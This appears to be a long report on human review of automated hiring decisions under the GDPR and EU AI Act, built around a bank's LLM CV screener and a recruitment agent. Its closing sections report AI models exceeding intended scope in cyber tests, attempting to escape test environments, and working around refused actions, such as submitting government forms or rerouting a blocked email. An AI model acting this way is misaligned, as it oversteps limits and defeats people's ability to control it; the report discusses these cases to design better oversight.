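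Uber had not shown that the review was much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to the summary of the ruling in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. TaxiPoint reports that Uber had also not made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

The company therefore has to prove that its review is real. The data protection authority was similarly concerned that meaningful human intervention did not always follow selections made by the automated tools of the Dutch tax service, the Belastingdienst, or that the tax service could not demonstrate that it did.

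In August 2026, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and the duty to inform drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the fine is the second-largest under European privacy law. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. The regulator found that Uber's systems could suspend drivers automatically for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

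### Five tests for a review

Two data protection authorities have published practical guidance on human review. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens released the final version of its tool in July 2025. According to its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the tool covers the same four areas as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is a self-assessment for EU institutions.

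The guidance and the Uber rulings support five tests that the bank could apply to its reviews. However, the Dutch draft is explicitly not a checklist, and the EDPS did not design its checklist as a formal compliance test.

| Test | The review passes if | The review fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The recruiter can depart from a score alone, and the job description says so | A manager has to approve each departure |
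| Competence | The recruiter could assess the CV without the tool and knows the tool's usual errors | The recruiter knows little more than the threshold |
| Time | The workload leaves time to form a judgment | The workload leaves time only to confirm the score |
| Access to facts | The recruiter sees the CV and can ask the applicant a question | The screen shows only the score and the justification |
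| Freedom from pressure | Agreeing and departing take the same effort and carry the same risk | Targets or managers discourage departures |

Failing even one test can make a review a formality. A recruiter with good training and plenty of time still can't change a decision without the authority to do so. The EDPS describes a case from 2020, when England's exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust school grades and its external advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm.

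Formal authority to override a system can also mean little if staff are afraid to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups for different levels of support. Staff could override the result, but they were told in their handbook that the system recorded every change. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that they rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment. If the bank asks for a written reason only when a recruiter disagrees with a score, it creates a milder form of this pressure. Asking for a short reason whether the recruiter agrees or disagrees would remove that difference in treatment.

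According to the Dutch draft, a competent reviewer needs at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. Fixed rules are easier to understand than machine learning. For an LLM, this understanding mostly means knowing the tool's usual errors and how much its scores vary. If this is too much for one person, the draft suggests that someone who knows the job can work with someone who knows the algorithm.

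The draft illustrates access to facts with an algorithm that flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late. A human reviewer might notice that the employee had a dentist appointment that day. A career gap on a CV may have an equally simple explanation, which the recruiter can learn only by asking. Because questions can burden applicants, the bank should ask them only when the answer could change the result.

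### How the tests compare with the four conditions

The five tests overlap with the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Causal power, the power to change the system or its effects, corresponds to authority but also requires a working override. Competence, time and access to facts all contribute to epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation.

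A recruiter who can no longer concentrate after 300 CVs lacks self-control in their sense, even with ample time for each CV. The EDPS checklist partly covers this by calling for a maximum workload per shift and rotation between tasks.

Fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, are the hardest to turn into a legal test. Freeing reviewers from pressure helps, but a recruiter under no pressure may still favour applicants from a familiar university. The resulting rejections would be human decisions, so Article 22 of the GDPR probably would not apply, but the oversight would not be effective.

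A recruiter can also have conflicting intentions without any ill will. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. These tasks conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who appear weaker. The bank's senior recruiter has both tasks, so a colleague with no stake in filling the vacancy would be a better overseer.

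### Four hundred scores in a day

If the bank now requires a recruiter to approve every score, and one recruiter clears 400 in an eight-hour day, each score gets 72 seconds, or 63 with an hour of breaks. At 240 words a minute, a recruiter can read about 290 words in 72 seconds. A 700-word CV takes nearly three minutes to read, without comparing it with the justification or the job requirements.

The recruiter may well have the authority and competence to reject a score, but the review fails the time test for most applicants, because reading 400 CVs at ten minutes each would take more than eight working days. In practice, it also fails the test for access to facts. Even if the CV is one click away, the recruiter does not have time to read it or contact anyone.

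Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, rejects the idea of an ideal review time because the time needed for a meaningful review depends on the context. Seventy-two seconds could be enough to confirm that an applicant lacks a licence the job legally requires, but it is not enough to judge whether eight years in a related field make up for a missing degree.

The recruiter may also have good reason to divide the time unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Spending 20 seconds on each of 340 scores leaves about six minutes for each of the other 60, enough that those applicants could receive a meaningful review. For the 340, the recruiter has done little more than click, and the bank would struggle to call their rejections human decisions. The bank could save time more safely on applicants above the threshold, because people will assess them again at interview.

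### What a low override rate proves

Suppose the recruiter changed eight of the 400 results, an override rate of 2%. This looks like rubber-stamping, but it could also mean that the tool is good. Using the earlier symbols, with $e$ for the share of wrong outputs, $h$ for the hit rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the override rate is

$$r = eh + (1-e)f$$

Very different reviewers can produce the same rate.

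| Wrong scores among 400 | Wrong scores caught | Good scores changed | Overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 40 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| 20, with changes made at random | 0.4 on average | 7.6 on average | 8 | 27 |

The top row describes a perfect reviewer and the bottom row a useless one. A low rate therefore proves nothing by itself. It becomes informative once the bank knows roughly how often the tool is wrong, because a recruiter cannot catch more errors than they make changes:

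$$h \le \frac{r}{e}$$

If independent assessments of a random sample show that 5% of scores are wrong, and the recruiter overrides only 1% of scores, the recruiter catches at most 20% of the wrong ones, even if every override is right.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. The EDPS checklist lists it as a possible performance indicator, alongside the error detection rate. Setting a target for the override rate would be a mistake, because recruiters could meet it by changing sound scores. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs sometimes overwrite outputs just to feel needed. A high rate does not prove that oversight is good. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed.

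To find out whether its recruiter is rubber-stamping, the bank needs evidence of what happens during the review. Both authorities recommend planting wrong outputs and having reviewers decide some cases without the system. If the software's records show that the recruiter made 390 of 400 approvals without opening the CV, the recruiter is rubber-stamping, whatever the override rate. After the Uber ruling, the bank should also keep examples in which a recruiter found information the tool lacked and changed the result.

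The Dutch draft warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, as it did in Poland. The bank should therefore tell its recruiters what it measures and why, and examine approvals as closely as overrides.

### Who takes the blame

Some researchers object that oversight duties can shift blame onto people who have little control. The Dutch draft cites Green and Wagner, who warned at a 2024 event that assessors can be blamed for harm caused by the decision to use an algorithm or by its poor design. Human review is then a superficial fix for a process that was already flawed. If an applicant complained of discrimination, for example, the bank could reply that a trained recruiter had approved the score.

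This would be unfair to the recruiter by the standards of Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A recruiter with 72 seconds per score did not have enough epistemic access to notice a subtle error. The manager who set the workload knew about it and could have changed it. Sterz and colleagues caution against using their definition as a model for legal liability, but it helps identify whose decisions made the error likely.

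The usual reply is that the law can prevent blame-shifting by giving overseers clear authority and placing duties on organisations. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, and Article 26(2) makes deployers responsible for choosing and supporting the overseers. Under the GDPR, the organisation that controls the data must be able to demonstrate compliance, and the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber rather than the employees in its risk team.

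This reply is convincing on liability towards applicants and regulators, but weaker on what happens inside the bank, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 determines how an employer treats a recruiter who misses an error. The EDPS checklist goes further. It calls for "systemic reviews, not scapegoating" after failures, including root-cause analysis, and for the right to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

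Provider duties also help only if the provider does not rely on the overseer to compensate for a poor system. The EDPS describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time or understanding of the system to challenge it. The bank can avoid this by testing, before it sets the quota, how many wrong scores its recruiters catch at a given workload. It should also record who approved the quota and let recruiters refuse a higher one without penalty.

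## Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output

Even a recruiter with enough time and authority needs software that lets them act against a score. Point (d) of Article 14(4) lists three ways to do this. Disregarding an output means not using it, overriding it means replacing it with a human decision, and reversing it means undoing an effect it has already had.

The overseer must be able to choose whether to disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation", so the "or" in the European Commission's text does not allow a provider to support only one of the three. The overseer can disregard the score until the rejection letter goes out, but after that would need a way to reverse the rejection.

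### The three acts on one CV

Suppose an applicant averages 62 and the tool marks the CV for rejection. To disregard the 62, the recruiter assesses the CV as if the tool had never scored it. The recruiter may still reject the applicant, but for their own reasons.

The application then has to continue without a score, which is easy to get wrong in code. If the software stores a missing score as 0, the applicant falls below the threshold of 65 and is rejected. If it sorts applicants by score, an unscored application may end up at the bottom of the list and go unread. The bank needs a separate status, such as "assessed without score", that works in every later step. It also needs staff who can assess CVs without the tool. AESIA's guide mentions a business continuity plan for restoring the process after someone switches the system off, and the bank could use the same plan for individual CVs.

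A recruiter who has already seen the score of 62 may find it hard to ignore. Passing the CV to a colleague who has not seen the score is more reliable.

To override the score of 62, the recruiter reads the CV, finds a master's degree that the model overlooked, and shortlists the applicant. The software has to store this decision beside the score and use it in every later step, including the interview calendar and the letters. The decision also has to remain in force after rescoring. Under the bank's rules, the tool rescores all applicants if someone changes a setting partway through a vacancy. In a careless design, the new score would cancel the recruiter's decision without warning.

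Punzi and colleagues ask providers whether overseers can adjust outputs beyond predefined exceptional cases, for example by correcting parsing errors or changing rankings. A closed list of exceptions suits an LLM badly, because nobody can list all its errors in advance. Correcting a parsing error also differs from overriding a score. If the recruiter restores a missing column of the CV and the tool then scores it 71, the recruiter has corrected the input, but the model has still made the assessment.

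The bank must reverse the rejection if the letter went out on Monday and the recruiter discovers the degree on Thursday. To do so, it must still have the CV and the application's earlier status, and it must stop anything the rejection triggered, such as deleting the file or excluding the applicant from similar vacancies. It must also tell the applicant. Software can restore a status in seconds, but it cannot free an interview slot that another applicant has taken, so the bank could keep one late slot open for each vacancy.

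### Whether running the model again is an override

The recruiter could also run the CV through the tool again. This discards the first output and replaces it with another from the same model and prompt. Regeneration alone is not an override, because no human decision has replaced the output.

When a recruiter runs the tool again and chooses which result to keep, whether the decision is human depends on the reason for that choice. A recruiter who has found the master's degree in the CV has a reason, independent of the model, to prefer an output that mentions it. If they would shortlist the applicant even with a second score of 62, they have made the decision themselves, and the new output only supplies a matching score. If they would instead accept the rejection or run the tool again, the result depends on chance.

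Chance can produce almost any result near the threshold. With the typical spread that Ul Haq and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Luna, a CV that averages 63 reaches 65 in about 31% of single runs. If a CV passes in a share $p$ of runs, the probability that it passes at least once in $n$ independent runs is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For five runs, this gives $1 - 0.69^5$, or 84%. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

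| Model and average score of the CV | Passes in one run | At least once in five | At least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, 63 | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna, 60 | 11% | 45% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Luna, 58 | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, 63 | 8% | 34% | 57% |

A recruiter who wants the first applicant to pass needs about three runs on average, or half a minute. A rejection takes fewer runs. Five runs include both a pass and a fail 84% of the time, so the recruiter can keep whichever they prefer. Averaging nine runs makes this harder, but the average for the same CV still reaches 65 about 7% of the time, and at least one of five such averages does so about 31% of the time.

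It is unfair for the recruiter to rerun only some CVs. Suppose two applicants both average 63, and the recruiter gives one of them five attempts because they attended a familiar university. That applicant has an 84% chance of passing, while the other has a 31% chance. The score the recruiter keeps looks like any other score, so regeneration can hide a preference that an open override would reveal.

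A similar problem in science is p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who uses an LLM to judge from food diaries whether people ate less. The researcher rewords the prompt, adjusts the temperature and reruns the analysis until the desired effect appears, then reports only that version. In tests for *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), choosing among models and prompts was enough to produce a false significant effect in 94.4% of cases where no real difference existed.

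That figure does not apply directly to a recruiter who only presses a rerun button, because changing the prompt or model gives more freedom. But it is a good reason not to let recruiters edit the prompt or switch models for a single applicant. Roy and colleagues found that the same score can mean different things with different models.

Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers fix the whole procedure in advance and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In their two test tasks, a set-up that had produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next in about 73% of cases. A job applicant cannot wait for a new model, but the bank can decide before any CVs arrive how many runs it will use and how it will combine them. It can also allow reruns when an output is unusable, regardless of what the recruiter thinks of the applicant. The template from Thomas and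 colleagues gives the example of rerunning an invalid output once with identical settings. If that rerun also fails, the bank could send the CV to a recruiter.

A rule for combining runs can even improve the result. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 records for a research review twice and reached different decisions on 94 of them. The two runs found 261 and 262 of the 316 records that belonged in the review. Keeping every record that either run kept would have raised this to 276, still missing the 40 that both runs dropped. It would also have left people with 548 records to check, compared with 493 or 509 after a single run. Such a rule favours inclusion, but it does so equally for every record.

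### Editing what the model wrote

An overseer can also edit part of an output. Unlike regeneration, editing adds human work to the result, but the unedited parts can still influence people. Suppose the recruiter changes the score from 62 to 68 but leaves a justification stating that the applicant has no finance qualification. The applicant gets an interview, and the interviewer reads that statement beforehand. If the recruiter instead rewrites the justification and leaves the score, the applicant is still rejected because 62 is below 65. An edit therefore overrides the output only if it changes the part that determines what happens next.

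People tend to keep much of an AI-written draft when they edit it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited LLM-generated text to match their own style. The edited texts became more like the participants' own writing but remained closer to LLM text than to what they had written without help. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), experts revised an AI-written draft on climate change. Most of the AI's sentences had a counterpart in the final report, though the report was longer and most of its sentences were new. Neither result shows that the editors missed errors, since they may have kept sentences because they were good.

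Editing can remove many errors, though omissions may be particularly hard to find. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

When the bank's recruiter overrides a score, they should write a two-sentence reason directly from the CV, and the software should hide the old justification from the interviewer. Writing a new reason may also be quicker than editing the old justifications, which would take more than 11 hours for 150 CVs at 4.5 minutes each.

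### Why the next output is unaffected

Overriding one score changes neither the model nor its instructions, so the model is likely to undervalue the same foreign degree again when another applicant has it. A new run uses no information from an earlier one unless the software adds it to the prompt.

Suppose 40 of 600 applicants hold degrees that the model undervalues by an average of four points, and the recruiter corrects three of their scores. The other 37 scores stay too low. Some of these applicants will score well by chance, which makes the pattern harder to notice. Applicants with averages below 55 reach a recruiter only through the random sample.

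The bank has three ways to correct later outputs:

- It can change a rule in the software, for example by sending every CV with a foreign degree to a recruiter. This works whenever the software recognises the degree.
- It can correct the instructions to the model. This makes the error less likely but does not rule it out.
- It can suspend use of the tool for that vacancy, or altogether, until someone has fixed the problem.

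The software team should try a corrected instruction on its whole test set, which should include enough CVs with foreign degrees. Suspending use of the system during testing is the safest choice, and Article 26(5) may require it. Punzi and colleagues also ask whether a system suspends itself when uncertainty or risk exceeds a set limit.

These measures do not help applicants the bank has already rejected, so it also has to find the other 37 applications, assess them again and reverse any wrong rejections.

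Before the software team changes the tool in response to a group of overrides, someone other than the recruiter who made them should check whether they reveal an error in the tool. If every override were fed back automatically, perhaps as an example in the prompt, a recruiter's preference for applicants from one university would spread to the whole batch.

### Keeping an override possible

Whether the recruiter can override an output depends on when it takes effect. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a required approval, where nothing happens until a person gives it, from a veto, where the process continues unless a person intervenes. Like the EDPS, they care about whether someone can act before the output takes effect, so a weekly review of unsent rejections can prevent harm just as live monitoring can.

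| Design | If the recruiter does nothing | What the recruiter can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold until a person confirms | No letter goes out | Disregard or override | The recruiter may confirm without reading |
| Delay for a week | The letter goes out after a week | Disregard or override during that week | Unread rejections go out on time |
| Immediate effect, earlier state kept | The letter has already gone | Reverse | Some effects are permanent |
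| Immediate effect, nothing kept | The letter has already gone | Ask the applicant to apply again | The bank may not know whom to ask |

Holding outputs and delaying them have different effects when there are too many to review in time. Suppose the tool proposes 400 rejections and a recruiter needs ten minutes for each CV. In five eight-hour days, the recruiter can read 240. With a one-week delay, the other 160 applicants receive rejections that nobody has reviewed, whereas with a hold they wait a few more days for the recruiter to read their CVs.

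A delay may also fail to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. Somebody could have stopped those 160 rejections, but nobody considered them, so they are probably still based solely on automated processing. Baum and Laux read Article 22 as requiring human review before a decision takes effect, and Article 14 as requiring an effective means of intervening. They argue that being able to intervene effectively may protect people better than a review in which someone just clicks "approve". That is plausible, but the bank needs to comply with both laws. It should hold every rejection until a recruiter has reviewed it, and give a second person the power to halt the process if the pattern of approvals looks wrong.

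For high-risk uses, AESIA's non-binding guide also usually recommends holding each action until a person validates it, even when there are many. It advises against relying on later reversal because the effects on people's rights may be hard to undo. In its examples, a doctor confirms or adjusts each dose from a smart insulin pump, and an official sets the amount of each family's aid after seeing the system's proposal.

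Holding a CV screener's output is easy because a rejection is rarely urgent. It is much harder to hold the output of a chatbot that talks directly to applicants. If a chatbot on the bank's careers page wrongly tells someone that their degree does not qualify, they may give up without applying. The bank could correct the answer later, but it may not know who read it. The main protection therefore has to come from limits set in advance. For example, the bank could let the chatbot quote the job requirements but have a person answer questions about whether someone meets them.

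### When people override good outputs

A system that makes overriding easy also makes it easy to replace a good output with a worse decision. Some of the strongest evidence comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against its recommendation. Workers hired after the companies introduced the test stayed substantially longer in their jobs.

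The researchers counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired. Among 445 managers, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had overruled the test only because they knew something it had missed, their hires should have stayed longer. The researchers also found no sign in hourly output data from some of the companies that these hires were more productive, which would have been another good reason to choose them.

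The study did not assign discretion at random, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. The finding is also specific to a test whose makers chose questions that predicted later performance. The bank has no evidence that its LLM's scores predict performance, so its recruiters have less reason to defer to them.

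According to *Man and machine* (2026), judges often depart from algorithmic advice, and one study found that some judges outperformed it. In a study of sentencing, however, the convict's race helped predict when judges would depart from the advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to correct the least accurate recommendations.

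These findings justify some limits on how recruiters override scores, but not preventing them from doing so. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override an output, whether or not a person is always present. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" might allow extra steps, such as a second opinion, but could hardly allow overrides to be blocked.

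A fixed quota of overrides stops the recruiter from overriding any more scores once it is used up. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models a caseworker who may override an algorithm only a set number of times, and whose best strategy is to save overrides for the cases where they do the most good. This is sensible advice for someone with limited time, but as a binding rule it would leave known errors in place. If 30 of 600 scores are wrong and the recruiter has ten overrides, at least 20 errors remain, even if the recruiter has found all 30. The caseworkers studied in the paper shifted their overrides towards services where places had recently opened up, so a quota would not necessarily direct overrides to the people who need them most.

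A bank can more easily justify limiting its recruiters' overrides if it has measured them against an independent standard and found that they do more harm than good. The limit should also leave a quick way to correct a clear error.

The case for deferring to an LLM also depends on how stable its score is. If a CV passes in four runs out of ten, requiring the recruiter to follow a single result leaves the decision to chance. The bank could let recruiters decide freely on CVs with average scores near 65, where another set of runs might give the opposite result. For an average of 40 or 90, it could ask a recruiter who wants to override the result to name a fact in the CV that the tool got wrong or missed, and have a colleague confirm that the fact is there.

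## Stopping a run and overseeing agents that act in steps

Disregarding, overriding and reversing all apply to a finished output. Point (e) of Article 14(4) requires that the overseer can also intervene in the system or halt it while it is working. In a single LLM run, people can act almost only before or after generation. An agent that works in steps gives them more chances to act while it is running.

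### Cancelling a run partway

Many tools stream their output, meaning the server sends each piece of text as soon as the model generates it. If the user presses "stop", the tool closes the connection or tells the server to end the run. Whether the server stops generating immediately depends on the service. Text already sent stays on the screen unless the tool removes it, and stopping the run does not undo anything other software has done with that text.

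Suppose the bank's tool drafts a 300-word letter at 60 words a second. It finishes in five seconds, by which time a recruiter who reads 240 words a minute has reached the twentieth word. The tool could slow the display to reading speed, but the letter would then take 75 seconds to appear, as long as it takes to read the finished version. The recruiter would save no time and would have to judge the beginning before seeing the end.

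The end of an output matters because a later sentence can change what an earlier one means. "The applicant has no finance degree" looks like a reason for rejection until the model adds that the applicant has passed a professional exam that the bank accepts instead. Some faults are obvious from a fragment, such as the wrong language, another applicant's name or a phrase that keeps repeating. If a run lasts several minutes, cancelling it when such a fault appears saves time and money. But cancelling protects the applicant no better than review does, because the recruiter could also discard the finished text before anyone acts on it.

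Cancelling matters more when the applicant receives the output as the model generates it. If the bank used a voice assistant for first interviews, a recruiter listening in could cut it off after a false statement. The recruiter would still have to correct that statement, because the applicant would already have heard it, but stopping the assistant might prevent another.

Cancelling also makes selective regeneration easier. If the output starts with the score, a recruiter can cancel every run with a score below 65 and try again, so the tool never produces a complete unfavourable output. The tool should therefore count a cancelled run as an attempt.

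### Filters that cut off text

Software can check text much faster than a person. An automatic filter is usually a set of rules or a second model that examines the output as it grows and ends the run if the text appears to break a rule. It works best with a buffer, which holds back the latest words so the filter can check them before the applicant sees them. At 60 words a second, a 30-word buffer delays the text by half a second. Without a buffer, the applicant may read text before the filter can withdraw it.

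A filter can catch only faults that are recognisable from a short passage, such as an insult or an account number. It would not catch output that undervalues a foreign degree. Filters also stop harmless text. A fraud investigator's CV may mention money laundering repeatedly, and a crude filter could end the run because of it. The bank should then send the CV to a recruiter, since running it again would probably trigger the same filter.

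For a single run, then, people can interrupt generation, but they can rarely judge its content in time.

### What a safe state means for text

Stopping a machine can be dangerous. If someone cuts the power to a robot arm holding a heavy part, the arm may drop it, so engineers design the arm to brake and hold its position. An autopilot cannot safely stop in mid-flight unless a pilot takes over.

Interrupting an LLM's run does not change the model, but software or people can misread the incomplete output. Some models write numbers digit by digit. If a run stops after the 6 of "63", a program that does not check whether the output is complete will read a score of 6 and reject the applicant. A medical chatbot can also mislead a reader if it writes that a patient may take a painkiller and stops before listing the exceptions. The bank's tool should therefore accept only outputs that the model finished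 and discard the rest.

The stop function also has to cover more than the model. If it halts only the scoring, the mailing program can keep sending queued rejections. A suitable stop button would end the current runs, send no new CVs to the model, ignore results that arrive late, and hold all letters and calendar entries. It has to be part of the ordinary software around the model, because a model may not follow an instruction to stop.

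### Half a batch

Suppose the bank's tool is scoring 600 CVs, 20 at a time with nine runs each. The recruiter notices that the average score is unusually low and presses the stop button.

| State of the application | Number | What careless software does | What a safe state requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine runs finished | 290 | Rejects everyone below 65 | Hold the results until someone finds the cause |
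| Some runs finished | 20 | Averages the runs it has | Discard the partial scores |
| No runs finished | 290 | Treats the missing score as 0 | Mark the CV as unscored |

The 20 partial scores follow a different standard from complete scores, even though they look usable. With GPT-6 Luna's typical spread, an applicant with a long-run average of 63 reaches 65 in about 7% of nine-run averages and about 16% of four-run averages, so pressing the stop button would have more than doubled this applicant's chance of reaching 65.

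The recruiter stopped the batch because of the finished scores, so those may be wrong too. If the cause is a fault in the prompt or a new model version, the bank has to correct it and rescore everyone. This would cost about $4 with GPT-6 Luna at the prices Ul Haq and colleagues give, so there is no reason to save the first half. If it was a false alarm, the tool can keep the 290 finished scores and continue with the rest.

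If the tool processes CVs as they arrive, a run stopped halfway will have covered only the people who applied early. A manager in a hurry might fill the interviews from that group, and later applicants would lose their chance because of when the run was stopped. The safe state should therefore block the shortlist as well as the letters. If the tool sends rejections immediately, stopping it cannot recall those already sent, and the bank has to reverse them one by one.

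### Where an agent can stop

Suppose the bank replaces its screener with an agent that also checks calendars, books interviews and writes to applicants. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists much the same tasks for recruitment agents and classifies such agents as high-risk.

Hydari and Iqbal describe the loop in which an agent works. The software assembles the context, including the goal, earlier results and available tools. The model generates text, which the software translates into an action, such as a search or an email. A tool carries out the action, and the result becomes part of the context for the next run.

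Before the tool call, the action is only text, but it is complete, unlike a half-written justification, and has not yet affected anyone. The software can show the recruiter a request to send a particular letter to a particular applicant and wait for a response. People still act only before or after each run, but in a task with 500 runs, the software could pause between runs hundreds of times.

Some of these points are not safe places to stop. Suppose the agent is moving an applicant's interview from Tuesday to Thursday. If it cancels the Tuesday slot and the recruiter presses the button before it books Thursday, the applicant has no interview. The software team can prevent this by making the agent book the new slot first, or by combining both changes into one action that happens completely or not at all. A stopped agent may also have left emails in a queue or started other programs, so the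 stop function should withdraw the agent's access to all tools.

### How variation builds up

An agent can depart from an earlier run at any step. If each step independently does so with probability $q$, the probability of at least one departure in $n$ steps is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

| Steps | 0.1% chance per step | 1% chance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |

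Even if each step has only a 0.1% chance of departing from the original run, 39% of repeats of a 500-step task will depart at some point. This figure assumes that the steps are independent, but real steps are not, because one departure changes the context for every later step. Many departures are harmless. The agent might open the CVs in a different order and still propose the same shortlist. But it might also find a different document, misread a rule and write to the wrong people.

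Fixing the seed does not solve this problem because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed cannot keep a webpage or a database unchanged. If the bank repeats a task an hour later, another applicant may have taken the Tuesday slot, and the agent has to do something else.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows how much repeated runs can differ. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. If each run had the same independent chance of going wrong, there would be a 31% chance of seeing no problem in five runs.

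Detecting rarer faults takes far more tests. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of runs, the bank needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A few successful trials are therefore weak evidence that the next run will be safe. Approving the agent's plan in advance doesn't guarantee a safe run either, because the agent may depart from the plan. Approving the exact action that the tool is about to carry out protects applicants better.

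### Matching oversight to the time available

To prevent harm, a person has to notice a problem, understand it and act before the effect becomes difficult to undo. If the bank's agent sends an invitation every two seconds and the recruiter needs a minute to notice a mistake and stop the agent, 30 wrong invitations go out. The bank therefore needs to know how quickly each action takes effect before deciding how to oversee that action.

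| Measure | Time the recruiter has | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | As long as necessary, because the agent waits | Sending rejections, withdrawing invitations |
| Alert-triggered intervention | As long as necessary if software blocks the action first | Writing to an address that belongs to no applicant |
| Continuous monitoring | Minutes, if harm builds up slowly | Watching the average score of a batch |
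| Later review | Days or weeks | Checking searches and unsent drafts |

Approval gives the strongest protection but makes the agent wait. The delay does little harm in recruitment, but approval may come too late in urgent tasks, such as blocking an attack on a computer network.

An alert is useful only if the person can still do something when it arrives. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and then alerts a human, so stopping that action does not depend on how quickly the human responds. If the software only sent an alert and let the action proceed, the human would have to intervene before the tool call finished.

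People who rely on alerts never hear about actions the classifier misses. False alarms also add up over a long task. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, it interrupts 39% of harmless 500-step tasks. The bank can reduce these interruptions by checking only the steps that affect someone outside the system.

Continuous monitoring requires a person to watch the agent as it works and to stay alert while nothing goes wrong. It works better for spotting trends than for catching single faulty actions. A recruiter can notice over ten minutes that the agent is rejecting unusually many people, but would probably miss one email in 40 that names the wrong vacancy.

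### Too many requests for approval

Requiring a person to approve every tool call can leave less time for the calls that matter. Suppose that for each of 600 applicants, an agent opens the CV, looks up the criteria, saves the score, checks the calendar and sends a letter, with each step needing its own approval. At ten seconds per approval, the 3,000 requests take the recruiter more than eight hours. Of those approvals, 2,400 are for steps that are unlikely to harm anyone, and the recruiter has not read any CV properly.

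The experiments with physicians and recruiters tested advice on a limited number of cases, so they do not directly measure how people handle hundreds of approval requests in a row. They still give reasons for concern. If three of the 3,000 actions are harmful, the recruiter sees 999 harmless requests for each harmful one. A recruiter who caught a third of the harmful actions, like the physicians who reviewed faulty drafts in the study by Biro and colleagues, would still let two go ahead. The recruiter could do worse than the physicians, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and faulty drafts were much more common in that study.

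The European standard on human oversight seems to cover this problem, since the contents list in DIN's preview includes the heading "Overload and conflict". The obvious remedy for the bank is to require approval only for the 600 letters and to show the CV and the reasons with each one. This adds little work because the bank already has to hold rejections for review. The bank can let the agent read files and save scores without asking, and check a sample later.

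When a person refuses an action, the agent must also be kept from achieving the same result another way. Most of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 were cases of what it calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, it submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Similarly, if the recruiter refuses to let the bank's agent email an applicant, the agent might send the same message in a calendar invitation.

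Telling the agent in its prompt to ask first is therefore not enough. Nannini and colleagues discuss limiting an agent's privileges outside the model, so that ordinary software controls which actions are possible. Besides blocking unapproved letters, the bank could have its calendar tool accept only a date, a time and a fixed text.

### What later review missed

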